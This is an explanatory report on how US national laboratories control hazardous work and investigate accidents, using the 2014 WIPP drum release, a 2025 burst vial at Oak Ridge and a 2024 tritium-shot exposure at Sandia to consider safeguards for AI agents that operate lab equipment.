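# Lessons from national laboratory accident investigations for AI agents that run physical experiments

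## How US national laboratories control hazardous work and investigate accidents

The US Department of Energy (DOE) has seventeen national laboratories, where people work with high voltage, intense X-rays, reactive chemicals and radioactive material. At some of these laboratories, AI agents now write procedures and send commands to instruments. An agent here is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools or equipment. Before a person does hazardous work, DOE wants to know what the task is, what could go wrong, who permitted it and within what limits. The same questions apply to an agent that can open a valve.

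### Who runs the laboratories and who answers for safety

DOE employees do little of the laboratory work. Contractors run sixteen of the seventeen laboratories under management and operating contracts. The contractor, usually a university, a company, a non-profit or a partnership of these, hires the staff, and DOE funds and oversees the work. Stanford University, for example, runs SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California.

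Safety duties roughly follow this split. The order in the Department of Energy's *Integrated Safety Management* (2011) applies to DOE's own offices, and contractors take on matching duties through a clause in their contracts (48 CFR 970.5223-1). DOE's line managers, from the Secretary of Energy through the program heads to the managers of field offices, are responsible for ensuring adequate protection, and the order bars them from delegating that duty to contractors. Inside DOE, an official may delegate a safety function only in writing, with any limits and the period of validity stated, and remains fully accountable for the results. For nuclear facilities, the delegation must name a suitably qualified person rather than a job title.

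After an accident, the Department of Energy (DOE) turns first to the contractor that runs the laboratory. When a high-voltage shock injured a worker at SLAC in December 2022, DOE gave Stanford the results of its investigation and held an enforcement conference with the laboratory's director and staff, then sent the director an enforcement letter (Department of Energy, 2024). The federal rule on worker safety at contractor-run sites, 10 CFR Part 851, also gives workers a legal right to stop dangerous work. In January 2026, DOE proposed removing several sections of the rule, according to *DOE Proposes Changes to Worker Health, Safety Regulations* (2026), a notice from AIHA, the industrial hygienists' association.

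### Five functions, followed through one task

DOE's system for building safety into all work is called Integrated Safety Management (ISM). The first ISM policy dates from 1996, and its successor, DOE's *Integrated Safety Management Policy* (2011), has five core functions and seven guiding principles. DOE's *A Basic Overview of Integrated Safety Management* (2022) explains that the functions form a continuous cycle. The rigour of each step should grow with the hazard.

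In a hypothetical example of the cycle, a researcher wants to clean machining oil off twenty small steel parts with warm acetone.

The researcher begins by defining the work as cleaning twenty parts with 200 millilitres of acetone at 40 °C, in one fume hood, in one afternoon. "Clean some parts" would be too vague, because nobody can analyse the hazards of a task with undefined limits. The detail needed depends on the job's complexity and risk, according to *Accident and Operational Safety Analysis* (Pegram, DeBusk and colleagues, 2012), the DOE handbook on analysing accidents and near misses.

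The next step is hazard analysis, which identifies in writing what could go wrong in the task, how, how badly, and which controls prevent or limit it. The handbook defines the terms for this step by reference to energy. A hazard is the potential for a flow of energy to do harm, a target is the person or object in its path, and a threat is whatever could release the energy. Acetone boils at 56 °C, and its vapour can catch fire far below room temperature. In the example, the energy is in the flammable vapour, the target is the researcher, and a threat might be a thermostat that sticks. Pegram and colleagues list human error, malfunctions of equipment, processes and facilities, and natural disasters as threats. A bad decision by software does not clearly fit any of these categories, though "operational process malfunctions" could be stretched to include it.

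Then the researcher and the manager choose controls. The handbook puts them in an order of preference, with elimination and substitution sharing the top place:

- Eliminate the hazard. The machine shop could deliver the parts clean, and then nobody needs a solvent.
- Substitute something milder, such as detergent and warm water.
- Engineer a barrier. A fume hood draws the vapour away, and a heater with a built-in ceiling of 45 °C cannot boil the acetone.
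- Instruct people, through a written procedure, a limit on volume or a warning sign. Safety staff call these administrative controls.
- Protect the person with goggles, gloves and a flame-resistant coat.

Controls lower on the list depend more on someone doing the right thing every time. Warm water will not catch fire even if the researcher forgets the procedure, but goggles help only if someone wears them. Interlocks, which block or shut down equipment in unsafe conditions regardless of who sent the command, are engineered barriers. A written instruction to an AI agent, such as "never heat acetone above 45 °C", counts as a procedure, so it ranks one step below a heater that cannot exceed that temperature.

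The fourth function is to perform the work within those controls, starting with a readiness check. Someone responsible for the task gives work authorization, which is formal permission to do a defined task within stated limits. Pegram and colleagues recommend that this person verify that the workers understand the method, that conditions will be as expected, and that the controls are in place. A group leader's signature may be enough to authorize cleaning twenty oily parts, but more complex or hazardous work requires more paperwork and a more senior signature. The authorized limits are the materials, settings, equipment and duration that need no new approval. If the acetone runs out and only hexane is on the shelf, the workers need approval to switch, because hexane is outside the limits even though it would also remove the oil. The switch must go through change control, the review required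 before anyone uses a new material, procedure or piece of equipment.

The last step is feedback. If the fume hood's alarm sounds twice during the afternoon, the researcher reports it, and the next version of the procedure specifies a different hood. For larger lessons, under the Department of Energy's *DOE Corporate Operating Experience Program* (2026), a headquarters office collects occurrence reports and accident investigations from across DOE, looks for trends, and maintains a database of lessons learned. Feedback at both scales is meant to catch differences between how work was planned and how people actually do it.

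### The seven guiding principles

The five functions are steps, and the seven principles are conditions that should hold at every step. In plain words:

1. Line managers are directly responsible for protecting workers, the public and the environment.
2. Everyone knows who holds which authority and who answers for what.
3. People have the experience, knowledge and skills that their responsibilities demand.
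4. Managers balance safety, research and operations when they allocate resources, and protecting people is a priority in all planning.
5. Before work starts, someone has evaluated the hazards, and there is agreement on which safety standards apply.
6. Controls fit the particular job and its particular hazards.
7. Everyone concerned has agreed on the conditions that operations must meet, both to begin and to continue.

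Under the first principle, line management responsibility, the person who assigns the work answers for its safety, and the safety department advises. One of the handbook's questions for reviewers is whether line managers show that they do not depend on support organizations to build safety into the work. A group leader therefore cannot avoid responsibility by saying that the safety office looked at the form. DOE wrote the principle long before AI agents could run instruments, but by the same logic, a group leader who lets an agent run one could hardly avoid responsibility by saying that the agent's developer had tested it.

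The competence principle is harder to apply to AI agents. The policy applies it to "personnel", and laboratories demonstrate competence with training records, formal qualifications and supervised practice. An agent may know more chemistry than the researcher but not know that a particular fume hood draws poorly on its left side. Its developer may also replace the underlying model between experiments. Someone would have to decide what counts as evidence of an agent's competence and how long that evidence remains valid.

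Operations authorization treats permission to run equipment as separate from access to it. A person with a room key or a control system password can start the equipment even if nobody has agreed on the conditions for starting it. People who have access often have permission too, because laboratories tend to hand out keys after training. Software can have working credentials for an instrument without any such step.

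The policy also expects a culture in which employees can raise safety concerns with management without fear of retaliation and managers support a questioning attitude in everyone. Stop-work authority, the right and duty of any worker to halt a task that looks unsafe, depends heavily on that culture.

### Nuclear facilities and ordinary laboratories

Nuclear facilities have much heavier controls. For each one, the contractor prepares and DOE approves a safety basis, a set of documents that show how the facility can operate safely and what limits it must keep. The main document is the documented safety analysis, which examines possible accidents and identifies the controls against them. Technical safety requirements then turn the most important controls into binding limits, such as a maximum quantity of material in one room. Subpart B of 10 CFR Part 830 requires the safety basis. The Department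 of Energy's *Hazard and Accident Analysis Handbook* (2018), since archived, guides analysts through a method that DOE accepts in advance as satisfying that rule. Under the ISM order, the lowest-level official who may approve a safety analysis is the most senior program officer at a field office, or that officer's deputy, unless a headquarters official with special authority over nuclear safety agrees to let someone at a lower level approve it.

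Facilities change constantly, and an analysis that was right last year may not describe the building today. So contractors screen changes for what the rule calls an unreviewed safety question. Before altering equipment or a procedure, or running an experiment that the analysis does not describe, the contractor asks in substance whether the change could

- make an accident in the analysis more likely or more severe,
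- create a kind of accident that the analysis does not cover, or
- reduce a margin of safety.

If any answer is "yes", DOE must approve the change before it goes ahead. Otherwise, the contractor may proceed. An unreviewed safety question can also arise without any change, if someone discovers that the existing analysis was wrong.

In this screening, staff check whether a change falls within existing analysis. That is easier to judge honestly than whether the change feels dangerous. But someone still has to notice the change and send it for screening. The 2014 radioactive release at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico, traces back to a change as small as a different absorbent in waste drums.

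All of this applies only to nuclear facilities in DOE's Hazard Categories 1, 2 and 3. An accident could have significant effects beyond the site if it happened at a Category 1 facility, on the site if at a Category 2 facility, and only close by if at a Category 3 facility. A chemistry laboratory, laser room or X-ray beamline normally has no safety basis in this sense. DOE's current facility safety order, *Facility Safety* (2026), likewise covers nuclear facilities and leaves explosive, chemical and industrial hazards to other rules. Accelerators have their own order, earlier versions of which included a comparable screening for "unreviewed safety issues". A new version was added to the contract for Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, on 18 August 2026.

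The same boundary applies to day-to-day operations. The Department of Energy's *Conduct of Operations* (2026) requires operators of nuclear facilities to have a system for authorizing changes in equipment status. A separate qualified person must check critical configurations. Operators must keep prompt and accurate logs, and corrections may not obscure the original entry. A laboratory that let an agent operate equipment would want most of these controls. Outside the three hazard categories, though, the order applies only where a DOE program office decides it should. Everywhere else, the laboratory relies on ISM, the worker safety rule and procedures that it largely writes itself, so the formality of change control varies.

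### When DOE appoints an Accident Investigation Board

Contractors investigate most of their own mishaps, but DOE appoints an Accident Investigation Board to find the causes of serious ones. The governing order, DOE O 225.1B, dates from March 2011. *DOE Accident Prevention and Investigation Program Update* (Staffo, 2016) lists the order's triggers for appointing a board. Since August 2025, the Office of Nuclear Energy, which oversees Idaho National Laboratory, has had its own version, *Accident Investigations* (NE O 225.1; Department of Energy, 2025), in which several thresholds are higher.

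| Trigger | DOE O 225.1B (2011) | NE O 225.1 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Any, from injury or exposure | Any, from injury or exposure |
| Time in hospital | More than five days | More than five days, for a serious injury or acute exposure |
| Lost workdays | Three or more employees in one accident | Three or more employees in one accident |
| External radiation dose to a worker | At least twice the legal limit | At least four times the legal limit |
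| Highly hazardous chemicals, at sites under the process safety rule | A catastrophic release, or an incident that could reasonably have led to one | A catastrophic release |
| Property | $2.5 million in damage or clean-up | $20 million in damage |

Both orders also list unplanned nuclear criticality (an accidental chain reaction), and both let the Secretary or Deputy Secretary call for a board at their discretion. Nearly every trigger requires harm to have already happened. The older order makes an exception for near misses with highly hazardous chemicals, but the Office of Nuclear Energy dropped it. So if an agent sent a dangerous command and an interlock blocked it, neither order would normally lead to a board, even if investigators could learn a lot from the incident.

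DOE rarely appoints accident investigation boards. Three accidents at sites under its Office of Science met the criteria for one between December 2022 and August 2023, according to the Department of Energy's *Managing an Accident Investigation Board* (2024): the shock at SLAC, a construction injury at Fermilab and a death during tree felling at Oak Ridge. DOE appointed the SLAC board two days after the accident, according to the Department of Energy's *Accident Investigation of the December 27, 2022, Electrical Shock Accident* (2023). Other investigators may already be at work when a board arrives, including the contractor, workplace safety regulators, the police and DOE's own enforcement staff, and witnesses are likely to be interviewed several times.

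Under NE O 225.1, an investigation board has a chairperson and three to six members, all of them federal employees with expertise related to the accident. At least one must be a trained accident investigator who has served on a board before. The chairperson and that investigator must come from a different duty station, and no member may belong to the management chain that runs or oversees the work being investigated. Site managers may check the draft for factual errors. A member who disagrees with the conclusions can publish a minority opinion in the report.

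Keeping an investigation independent can exclude the people who know the equipment best, because they usually work for contractors. The Department of Energy therefore advised chairpersons in 2024 to consider contractors without a conflict of interest as members or advisers. NE O 225.1 allows them only as advisers.

DOE revised or cancelled about 58 directives in August 2026, according to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026), which makes it harder to tell which of these orders are in force. DOE probably did not replace O 225.1B or the ISM order, O 450.2, that month. In February 2026, a list of directives from the DNFSB, the independent federal board that oversees safety at defence nuclear facilities, still included the 2011 version of O 225.1B. Fermilab's contract list is stronger evidence because it includes the August changes. Both orders are unchanged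 there since the contract was awarded, although a modification of 18 August 2026 replaced or removed dozens of others. The orders on safety reporting and on reporting occurrences were among those removed. The list is not proof, because a cancelled order can stay in a contract for years unless the contract is also changed.

### How a board finds causes

The acetone vapour in the earlier example could ignite if the heater with the built-in temperature limit broke and the researcher borrowed an ordinary hot plate from next door. A board investigating the fire would sort its findings into categories that Pegram and colleagues define in their glossary.

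- The direct cause is the immediate event or condition that produced the accident. Here, vapour met a hot surface.
- A contributing cause made the accident more likely in combination with others but would not have produced it alone. Perhaps the hood was drawing weakly.
- A root cause is one whose correction would prevent the accident from happening again. The laboratory had no review for borrowed equipment.
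- A judgment of need is the board's statement of what must be corrected to prevent a recurrence: the laboratory needs to put replacement heaters through change control.

NE O 225.1 requires each root and contributing cause to support a judgment of need. The contractor then writes a corrective action plan and tracks it to completion.

Boards use three core techniques to reach these findings, including events and causal factors analysis and change analysis. In the first, the board charts the sequence of events and the conditions that shaped each one. In change analysis, it compares the accident with the plan for the work, or with the same work when it went well, and decides which differences mattered. This comparison would immediately reveal the broken heater.

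In barrier analysis, investigators examine how each thing that should have stood between the hazard and the person performed, and why it failed. Staffo gives an example in which the hazard was a 13,200-volt cable and the target was a pipefitter. One barrier was the engineering drawings, but they were preliminary and did not show the cable, and nobody had used as-built drawings to find the utility lines. Another was a permit for digging indoors, which the crew never obtained because neither the pipefitters nor the utility specialist knew that they needed one. Staffo then links each failure to ISM. The missing permit is linked to three of the five functions: defining the work, analysing the hazards and controlling them.

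That table deliberately places no blame on the pipefitter. The handbook assumes that the organization around a worker creates the conditions for major accidents, and that individual errors do not cause them. This assumption could fit some accidents badly, but it keeps a board from ending its investigation at "the researcher used the wrong hot plate", and it would do the same for "the agent sent the wrong command". The Department of Energy (2024) took a similar approach when it revised its standard on causal analysis, adding ideas about human performance to support both accident investigations and prevention.

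If organizational weaknesses exist before an accident, a laboratory can look for them without waiting for an injury. Pegram and colleagues describe an "operational safety review", in which a contractor applies accident investigation methods to near misses and minor events. The review is voluntary and needs no federal staff. Because there is no accident to hold management's attention, the handbook advises anyone who wants a review to first write a paper justifying the time and money.

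## The wrong absorbent at Los Alamos and the 2014 release at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) is a repository in a salt bed about 650 metres below the desert near Carlsbad, New Mexico. It holds waste containing plutonium, americium and similar elements, mostly left over from making nuclear weapons. At 23:14 on 14 February 2014, an air monitor underground detected radioactive particles. Drum 68660, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, had burst. Ten weeks earlier, workers there had packed it with wheat-based cat litter, and their approved procedure called for an absorbent of that kind.

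Both sites were nuclear facilities with a safety basis, so the heaviest of DOE's controls applied at each end of the drum's journey.

### The release and its cost

Nobody was underground when the drum burst. The ventilation system switched the mine's exhaust to filters, but some air leaked past them through dampers that did not seal. According to the Department of Energy's *Operating Experience Summary* (2015), 21 people took in radioactive material, and monitoring found traces outside the site. The doses were low.

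Investigators could not safely reach the drum at first, so the Department of Energy divided the investigation into two phases. The Phase 1 report, its *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014), covers the escape to the surface. The Accident Investigation Board concluded that this part of the accident was preventable. Besides the leaking dampers, it criticized maintenance and the slow response to the alarm. East Idaho News' *Federal Investigators Issue Report on Radiation Leak at US Waste Dump* quotes one cause as a "failure to fully understand, characterize, and control the radiological hazard". In Phase 2, the board investigated why the drum had burst, and it published its report in April 2015.

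WIPP put no more waste underground until January 2017. DOE's September 2014 recovery plan estimated that reopening the repository would cost $242 million, excluding the new ventilation system it also needed. DOE later agreed to a settlement with New Mexico worth about $74 million. In 2016 the Los Angeles Times estimated the eventual total at more than $2 billion, but much of that is the cost of running WIPP for longer, so the total depends on how many years the closure adds to its operation.

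### Why the absorbent mattered

The waste in the drum was largely nitrate salts left over from purifying plutonium decades earlier. These salts are oxidizers, so they can supply the oxygen that a fire would otherwise take from the air. Potassium nitrate does this in gunpowder, which is why gunpowder can burn inside a closed barrel.

Some of the old drums also held acidic liquid. WIPP accepts almost no free liquid, so workers at Los Alamos had to open these drums in a glovebox, soak up the liquid and repack the contents. The absorbent had to hold the liquid without reacting chemically.

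Zeolite, a mineral in some cat litters, meets both requirements. It consists mainly of aluminium, silicon and oxygen, and it cannot burn. Mixing enough of it into nitrate salts also dilutes them, so that they feed a fire less well. Wheat litter soaks up liquid too, but it is mostly starch and other plant material, which makes it a fuel. In idealized form, with CH₂O standing for one unit of carbohydrate and sodium nitrate for the salts, the reaction is:

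5 CH₂O + 4 NaNO₃ → 2 Na₂CO₃ + 3 CO₂ + 2 N₂ + 5 H₂O

Everything on the left side of the equation is solid. On the right, ten of the twelve units are gases once the water has boiled. The reaction gives off a great deal of heat. It needs no air, so a lid does not stop it. The actual drum contained several salts, acid and other organic substances, so its chemistry was more complicated than this equation.

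"Organic" here has its chemical meaning, roughly "made of carbon compounds". Wheat is organic in this sense no matter how it was grown, and so are most plastics.

### From zeolite to "organic absorbent"

Los Alamos staff knew that the absorbent could be a problem almost two years before they packed drum 68660. In March 2012 they paused work on nitrate waste because of concerns about WasteLock 770, the absorbent then in use. WasteLock is also organic, a polymer similar to the one in disposable nappies.

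The laboratory's specialists in difficult waste specified zeolite in a white paper that May, based on burning tests on nitrate salts at New Mexico Tech's centre for energetic materials. The laboratory then adopted this recommendation in a "solution package", an internal document on how to process a group of problem drums. It called for 1.2 parts of zeolite to one part of salts. If everyone had followed it, the wheat litter would never have been brought into the building.

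But people at the glovebox worked from an operating procedure, which the laboratory revised that summer to require an "organic absorbent", at a minimum of 1.5 parts to one part of waste. Both the material and the ratio now differed from those in the solution package. The higher ratio would have increased the margin of safety with zeolite, but with an organic absorbent it meant adding more fuel.

In September 2012 the laboratory bought Swheat Scoop, a brand of wheat litter. Checking the purchase against the procedure would have shown that it complied.

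Unlike the usual unauthorized substitution, such as hexane in the earlier acetone example, the wheat litter at Los Alamos was within the authorized limits. The change had already been made in the written procedure, so a careful worker would carry it out more reliably than a careless one. An AI agent that followed the procedure exactly would also carry it out reliably.

Operators had been adding WasteLock, an organic absorbent, to waste for some time, so the new wording in the procedure, which specified an organic absorbent, may have looked normal. Only someone who knew why the work had stopped in March would have found it alarming.

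### What each check tested

On 4 December 2013, workers opened an old drum of nitrate waste. They neutralized its acidic liquid, absorbed it with Swheat Scoop and repacked the waste. Part of it went into drum 68660, which reached WIPP in late January. By then the procedure and the drum had passed seven checks between them.

| Check | What it tested | Why the wheat litter passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed safety question screening | Whether the revised procedure might fall outside the safety basis | The reviewer had to recognize "organic absorbent" as a fuel |
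| Operator training | Whether workers could carry out the procedure | The mistake was in the procedure |
| Radiography | Whether X-ray images showed free liquid, pressurized cans or other banned items | X-rays show shapes and densities, and say little about how materials react |
| Assay | How much plutonium and other radioactive material the drum held | Radiation from the waste carries no information about the absorbent |
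| Gas analysis | Whether hydrogen, methane or solvent vapours had collected under the lid | Nitrates and starch give off mainly other gases, and at first the reaction was slow |
| Certification | Whether the measurements and the written history of the waste met WIPP's criteria | The history did not properly describe the repackaging |
| Receipt inspection | Whether the labels and papers matched and the outside was clean and intact | Nobody opens the drum |

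Most of these checks worked as designed. The drum probably contained the stated amount of plutonium and no banned objects. But none of the measurements tested whether the contents were compatible with each other, so sharper X-ray images or a more precise assay would not have helped.

Certification had a better chance of catching the mistake because it relied partly on "acceptable knowledge", WIPP's term for the written record of how a site produced and handled its waste. If that record had named a wheat product alongside nitrate salts, a chemist reading it could have stopped the shipment. The record for this waste omitted important information about the repackaging, which the board counted as a contributing cause. Investigators could not fill in all the gaps even after the accident. The Department of Energy's *WIPP TAT Fact Sheet* notes that Los Alamos had not fully documented how workers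 treated the waste in drum 68660.

The safety screening was the only one of the seven that examined whether the instruction was acceptable. It took place when the procedure changed, well over a year before workers packed this drum. The form included a question about whether the change could create a new kind of accident, and the correct answer was "yes". To know that, the reviewer needed either some knowledge of chemistry or a copy of the white paper, neither of which the form could provide.

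The later checks therefore added less protection than their number suggests. They could catch a drum that differed from what the procedure should produce, such as one with liquid at the bottom, but not one that workers had packed exactly as instructed. A later section discusses the hazard analysis question of whether software could have caught the discrepancy by comparing the documents.

### Foaming and smoke

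Some workers processing nitrate drums saw the waste foam and give off smoke, but the work continued despite this warning.

The workers may not have seen foaming as a reason to stop. Neutralizing an acid releases heat and, with some neutralizers, gas, so people who do it every week expect some fizzing. Smoke is harder to dismiss, because over nitrate waste it suggests that the oxidizer is reacting with a fuel. But the workers had no written description of which reactions were normal and which meant that the mixture was wrong, and their procedure had all its approvals.

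Managers also did not resolve concerns that staff had raised about the work. The board treated this as a weakness in the laboratory's safety culture. Staff asked questions, as DOE's policy calls for, but no one re-examined the absorbent as a result.

DOE's rules gave each of these workers the right to stop the job. The foaming shows that this right does little good if workers cannot tell a dangerous sign from a routine one. An organization could fix that by writing down in advance what the work should look like and which observations should make workers stop.

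### Why the drum took ten weeks to burst

DOE also asked scientists from several national laboratories, led by Savannah River, to work out what had happened inside the drum. This Technical Assessment Team concluded that the drum's contents were incompatible and arranged in a way that let them react and give off heat (Department of Energy, 2015). The reactions accelerated into a thermal runaway, and the gas they produced pushed the lid out of place. Hot material then escaped and reacted further outside the drum, causing the damage in the room.

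In the team's experiments, various combinations of nitrate salt, Swheat Scoop, nitric acid and oxalate heated themselves at temperatures below 100 °C, according to the report, as quoted by the North Carolina radio station WFAE (2015). The drum therefore needed no outside source of heat. A computer model of the runaway heating also matched the roughly seventy days between the drum's packing and its bursting.

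A reaction related to gunpowder can have such a long delay because a drum warms up only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. Chemical reactions speed up steeply with temperature, while heat loss grows only in proportion to the temperature difference between the drum and its surroundings.

In an illustration with invented numbers, the contents of a drum produce 1 watt of heat at room temperature. Heat production doubles with every 10 °C of warming, and the drum loses 0.2 watts for each degree above room temperature. At 10 °C above room temperature, the contents produce 2 watts and the drum loses 2 watts, so it stops warming and is safe.

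If the same drum starts at 1.1 watts, it produces 2.2 watts at 10 °C above room temperature but loses only 2. It also produces more heat than it loses at every higher temperature, so it keeps warming until something fails. If its contents absorb 100 kilojoules per degree of warming, the runaway takes about four months. The drum is less than 25 °C warmer than the room for more than nine-tenths of that time, and an inspector who touched it in the first few weeks would notice very little.

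The illustration also suggests why other drums with wheat litter stayed intact. Workers packed a second drum from the same parent drum, with the same litter. According to an account circulated by the Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog organization, the second drum's other contents differed slightly, and it stayed intact at Los Alamos while staff monitored its temperature. A small difference in composition or packing could have kept one drum on the safe side of the threshold while the other crossed it, though nobody has shown that this happened.

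The drum contained two organic additives, the cat litter used as an absorbent and the triethanolamine used as a neutralizer, so the popular story about cat litter is incomplete. The Department of Energy lists both, along with the nitrate residues, as parts of a potentially reactive mixture. Triethanolamine reacts with nitric acid to form a nitrate salt that contains both fuel and oxidizer. Replacing the litter with zeolite would have removed most of the fuel, but the neutralizer would have remained.

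How much each ingredient contributed is still uncertain. According to the Los Alamos Study Group account, the team could not be completely sure why the drum had burst, partly because most of the accident site was out of reach. A model that reproduces a seventy-day delay is good evidence that a runaway reaction of this kind was possible, but weaker evidence for any particular mixture, since several might give a similar delay. The general finding that the drum's contents were incompatible does not depend on knowing the exact mixture.

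### The board's causes and the typing error

Many people believe that a typing error caused this accident. In the popular account, someone wrote "organic" where the specialists had meant "inorganic", perhaps after mishearing it as "an organic" in a meeting, and the laboratory bought the wrong cat litter.

The account has some merit, because the specialists had specified an inorganic mineral and the procedure called for an organic material. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *DOE Accident Investigation Board Concludes* also describes the use of organic material as the central problem. If the procedure had used the word "inorganic", drum 68660 would probably still be intact.

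The board nevertheless attributed the root causes to failures by the laboratory's contractor and its federal overseers. The Department of Energy's *Phase 2 AIB Slides* list the direct cause as a heat-producing reaction between incompatible materials in the drum. The local root cause was that Los Alamos National Security (LANS), the contractor running the laboratory, did not understand or effectively implement its hazardous waste permit and the controls that DOE's Carlsbad office had directed. The systemic root cause was that DOE's field offices had not ensured that Los Alamos developed sound procedures for repackaging and treating the waste, with suitable controls and rigorous review and approval.

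The board added twelve contributing causes. The most relevant are these:

- LANS did not have an adequate process for identifying and controlling hazards, and so it specified and used an incompatible absorbent.
- The programme that certified the waste for WIPP did not capture all the available information about how Los Alamos had repackaged it.
- Managers at Los Alamos did not resolve the concerns that employees raised.
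- DOE's own offices did not oversee the work well enough to find these weaknesses.

The typing error fails DOE's test for a root cause because correcting a single word would not have prevented a recurrence. The next revision of the procedure could have introduced a different incompatible material, and the same reviewers would have approved it.

The documents also suggest more than a typo, because the ratio changed along with the absorbent, from 1.2 to 1.5, when the solution package was copied. Confusion over the word "inorganic" does not explain why the organic neutralizer was there, either. Los Alamos used wheat litter for more than a year, and each drum was another opportunity to ask what was in the litter. According to the Los Alamos Study Group account, an estimated 113 drums containing it were in temporary storage in Texas and 57 were still at Los Alamos after the accident, with most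 of the others already underground.

The typing error may well have put the wrong word into the procedure, but the board's findings on why it stayed there are more useful for preventing another accident. People and language models will always make mistakes when they turn technical recommendations into instructions. Los Alamos lacked a review in which someone with the relevant knowledge had to confirm that the instructions matched the recommendation.

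DOE's later changes addressed the causes the board had identified. Since 2016, WIPP's acceptance criteria have required a documented evaluation of whether the materials in a waste stream are chemically compatible. None of the seven earlier checks had provided one. In 2017, Los Alamos began treating the drums of nitrate salts and wheat litter still on its site by mixing their contents with water and zeolite.

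## A burst vial at Oak Ridge and a tritium experiment at Sandia

Nitric acid and organic material also mixed in a glass vial at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The vial burst on 4 August 2025 and contaminated five workers with promethium-147, a radioactive metal. A year earlier, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico had given a small group of workers unplanned radiation doses.

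Both accidents were far smaller than the release at WIPP, and DOE pursued them through enforcement, without an Accident Investigation Board. However, they happened in research, which is closer to the work AI agents do. Researchers often change their methods, and they run an experiment because they do not know how it will turn out.

### The vial at Oak Ridge

Two of the five workers were next to a fume hood, recovering promethium-147. According to *Energy Department Flags Hazard and Training Concerns After Promethium Vial Bursts* (2026), an article about DOE's enforcement letter in the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety, the vial held 8-molar nitric acid, about 200 millicuries of promethium, immersion oil (a liquid microscopists put between a lens and a sample) and leftover ligands (molecules that bind to metal atoms). The mixture suggests the promethium came from an earlier experiment.

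The open front of a fume hood does not stop a spray of liquid and glass, and a staff member at the hood had contamination on the neck, head and face. The three workers farther away had it on the soles of their shoes, so some of the material had probably reached the floor.

The highest reading was 22,727,250 disintegrations per minute per 100 square centimetres. For most materials of this type, DOE's radiation protection rule, 10 CFR Part 835, uses a value of 5,000 to identify surfaces that need controls. The reading was about 4,500 times that value, yet it corresponds to only one twenty-thousandth of the promethium in the vial.

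The Oak Ridge workers' doses can't be read directly from their contamination readings, because the doses depend on how much promethium-147 the workers inhaled and how long the rest stayed on their skin. The annual legal limits for a DOE worker are 5 rem for the whole body and 50 rem for the skin. Promethium-147 emits electrons that travel at most about half a millimetre in tissue, so from outside the body they reach little more than the skin. Inhaling it is more serious. By standard dose factors, a person who inhaled about 0.4 millicuries, or one five-hundredth of the vial's promethium, would receive roughly 5 rem.

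DOE sent its enforcement letter on 20 November 2026 to UT-Battelle, the contractor that runs the laboratory. Such letters set out concerns for managers to address and carry no fine. Workers had moved this task from open beakers to a small sealed vial. Nobody recognized that the change affected the hazards, so UT-Battelle did not carry out its activity-specific hazard analysis. Its safety summary for the work did not list gas generation or rupture of the vial as credible hazards, and it had no formal procedure or training for the task.

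The change may even have looked like an improvement, because a small closed vial holds less liquid than a beaker and is harder to spill. The acid, the promethium and the hood could all stay the same, so a reviewer comparing lists of materials from before and after the change would have found nothing new.

### How gas builds up in a sealed vial

Nitric acid is an oxidizer, like the nitrate salts in the WIPP drum, and it can slowly turn oil and ligands into gas. With CH₂ standing for one unit of a simple oil, one possible reaction is:

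CH₂ + 2 HNO₃ → CO₂ + 2 NO + 2 H₂O

Each unit of oil yields three molecules of gas. In a hypothetical example, a vial has 5 millilitres of empty space above the liquid and contains 10 milligrams of oil, less than a drop. If all the oil reacted, it would produce about 50 millilitres of gas at room temperature and pressure. Confined to the empty space, that gas would add about ten atmospheres of pressure, more than most laboratory vials can withstand. Complete reaction is unlikely at room temperature, and some of the gas would dissolve, but even a tenth of that gas would double the pressure in the vial.

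Radiation also makes gas, by splitting water, acid and organic molecules. In 200 millicuries of promethium-147, 7.4 billion atoms decay each second, and each releases an electron with an average energy of about 62,000 electronvolts. If every 100 electronvolts produced one molecule of gas, the vial would gain about 0.016 millilitres of gas a day, and its pressure would take ten months to rise by one atmosphere. At that rate, the chemical reaction is the more likely cause of a burst, unless the vial had been closed for a very long time.

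In an open beaker, the same gas would have risen into the hood's exhaust and probably gone unnoticed, so the workers could have done the task many times without learning that it produced gas. Their experience with beakers was evidence only that the recovery process was safe in an open vessel.

The hazard is well known in chemistry. Many universities tell researchers in their waste guidance to keep nitric acid apart from organic liquids and to use vented caps, because closed waste bottles burst in this way. Someone at Oak Ridge probably knew this, but nobody had an occasion to bring it up because there was no hazard analysis of the new vial.

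### The tritium shot at Sandia

Sandia's Z machine stores electrical energy in banks of capacitors and releases it through a small target in about a ten-millionth of a second. The current creates a magnetic field that crushes the target. Physicists call each firing a shot. In a tritium shot, the fuel in the target includes tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Tritium fuses with deuterium, another heavy form of hydrogen, far more readily than deuterium fuses with itself:

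D + T → ⁴He + n + 17.6 MeV

The neutron, n, carries about 14 of the 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV) released. That is nearly six times the energy of a neutron from the fusion of two deuterium nuclei, so the neutron can pass through more shielding.

If researchers replaced 1% of the deuterium in a fuel at about 58 million °C with tritium, the number of neutrons would roughly quadruple, and about three-quarters of them would have the higher energy. People would then have to stand twice as far away to receive the same dose, assuming the dose falls with the square of the distance.

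The workers' doses came from radiation emitted during the shots, not from breathing in radioactive tritium gas, according to Bullen (2025), *Sandia National Laboratories (SNL) Report for December 2024*, a memo by an engineer at the DNFSB. Sandia's contractor, National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia (NTESS), fired three tritium shots, on 24 April, 30 April and 5 June 2024. It had approved work plans for them. For every shot, staff also set up an approved neutron exclusion boundary, which they had extended to keep people farther from the machine.

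After the June shot, dosimeter readings in the work areas pointed to a possible exposure outside the boundary. NTESS collected and processed all the dosimeters along the boundary and in occupied areas. Converting their readings into doses was difficult because a dosimeter's response depends on the energy of the neutrons. Staff tried every neutron code available, and most indicated a potential exposure above "the allowable limit" outside the boundary.

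Bullen does not specify which limit this was. Several are possible:

| Yardstick | Dose in a year |
|---|---|
| Legal limit for a DOE worker | 5 rem |
| DOE's administrative control level for a worker | 2 rem |
| Legal limit for a member of the public in a controlled area | 0.1 rem |
| Average among DOE workers with a measurable dose, 2024 | 0.057 rem |

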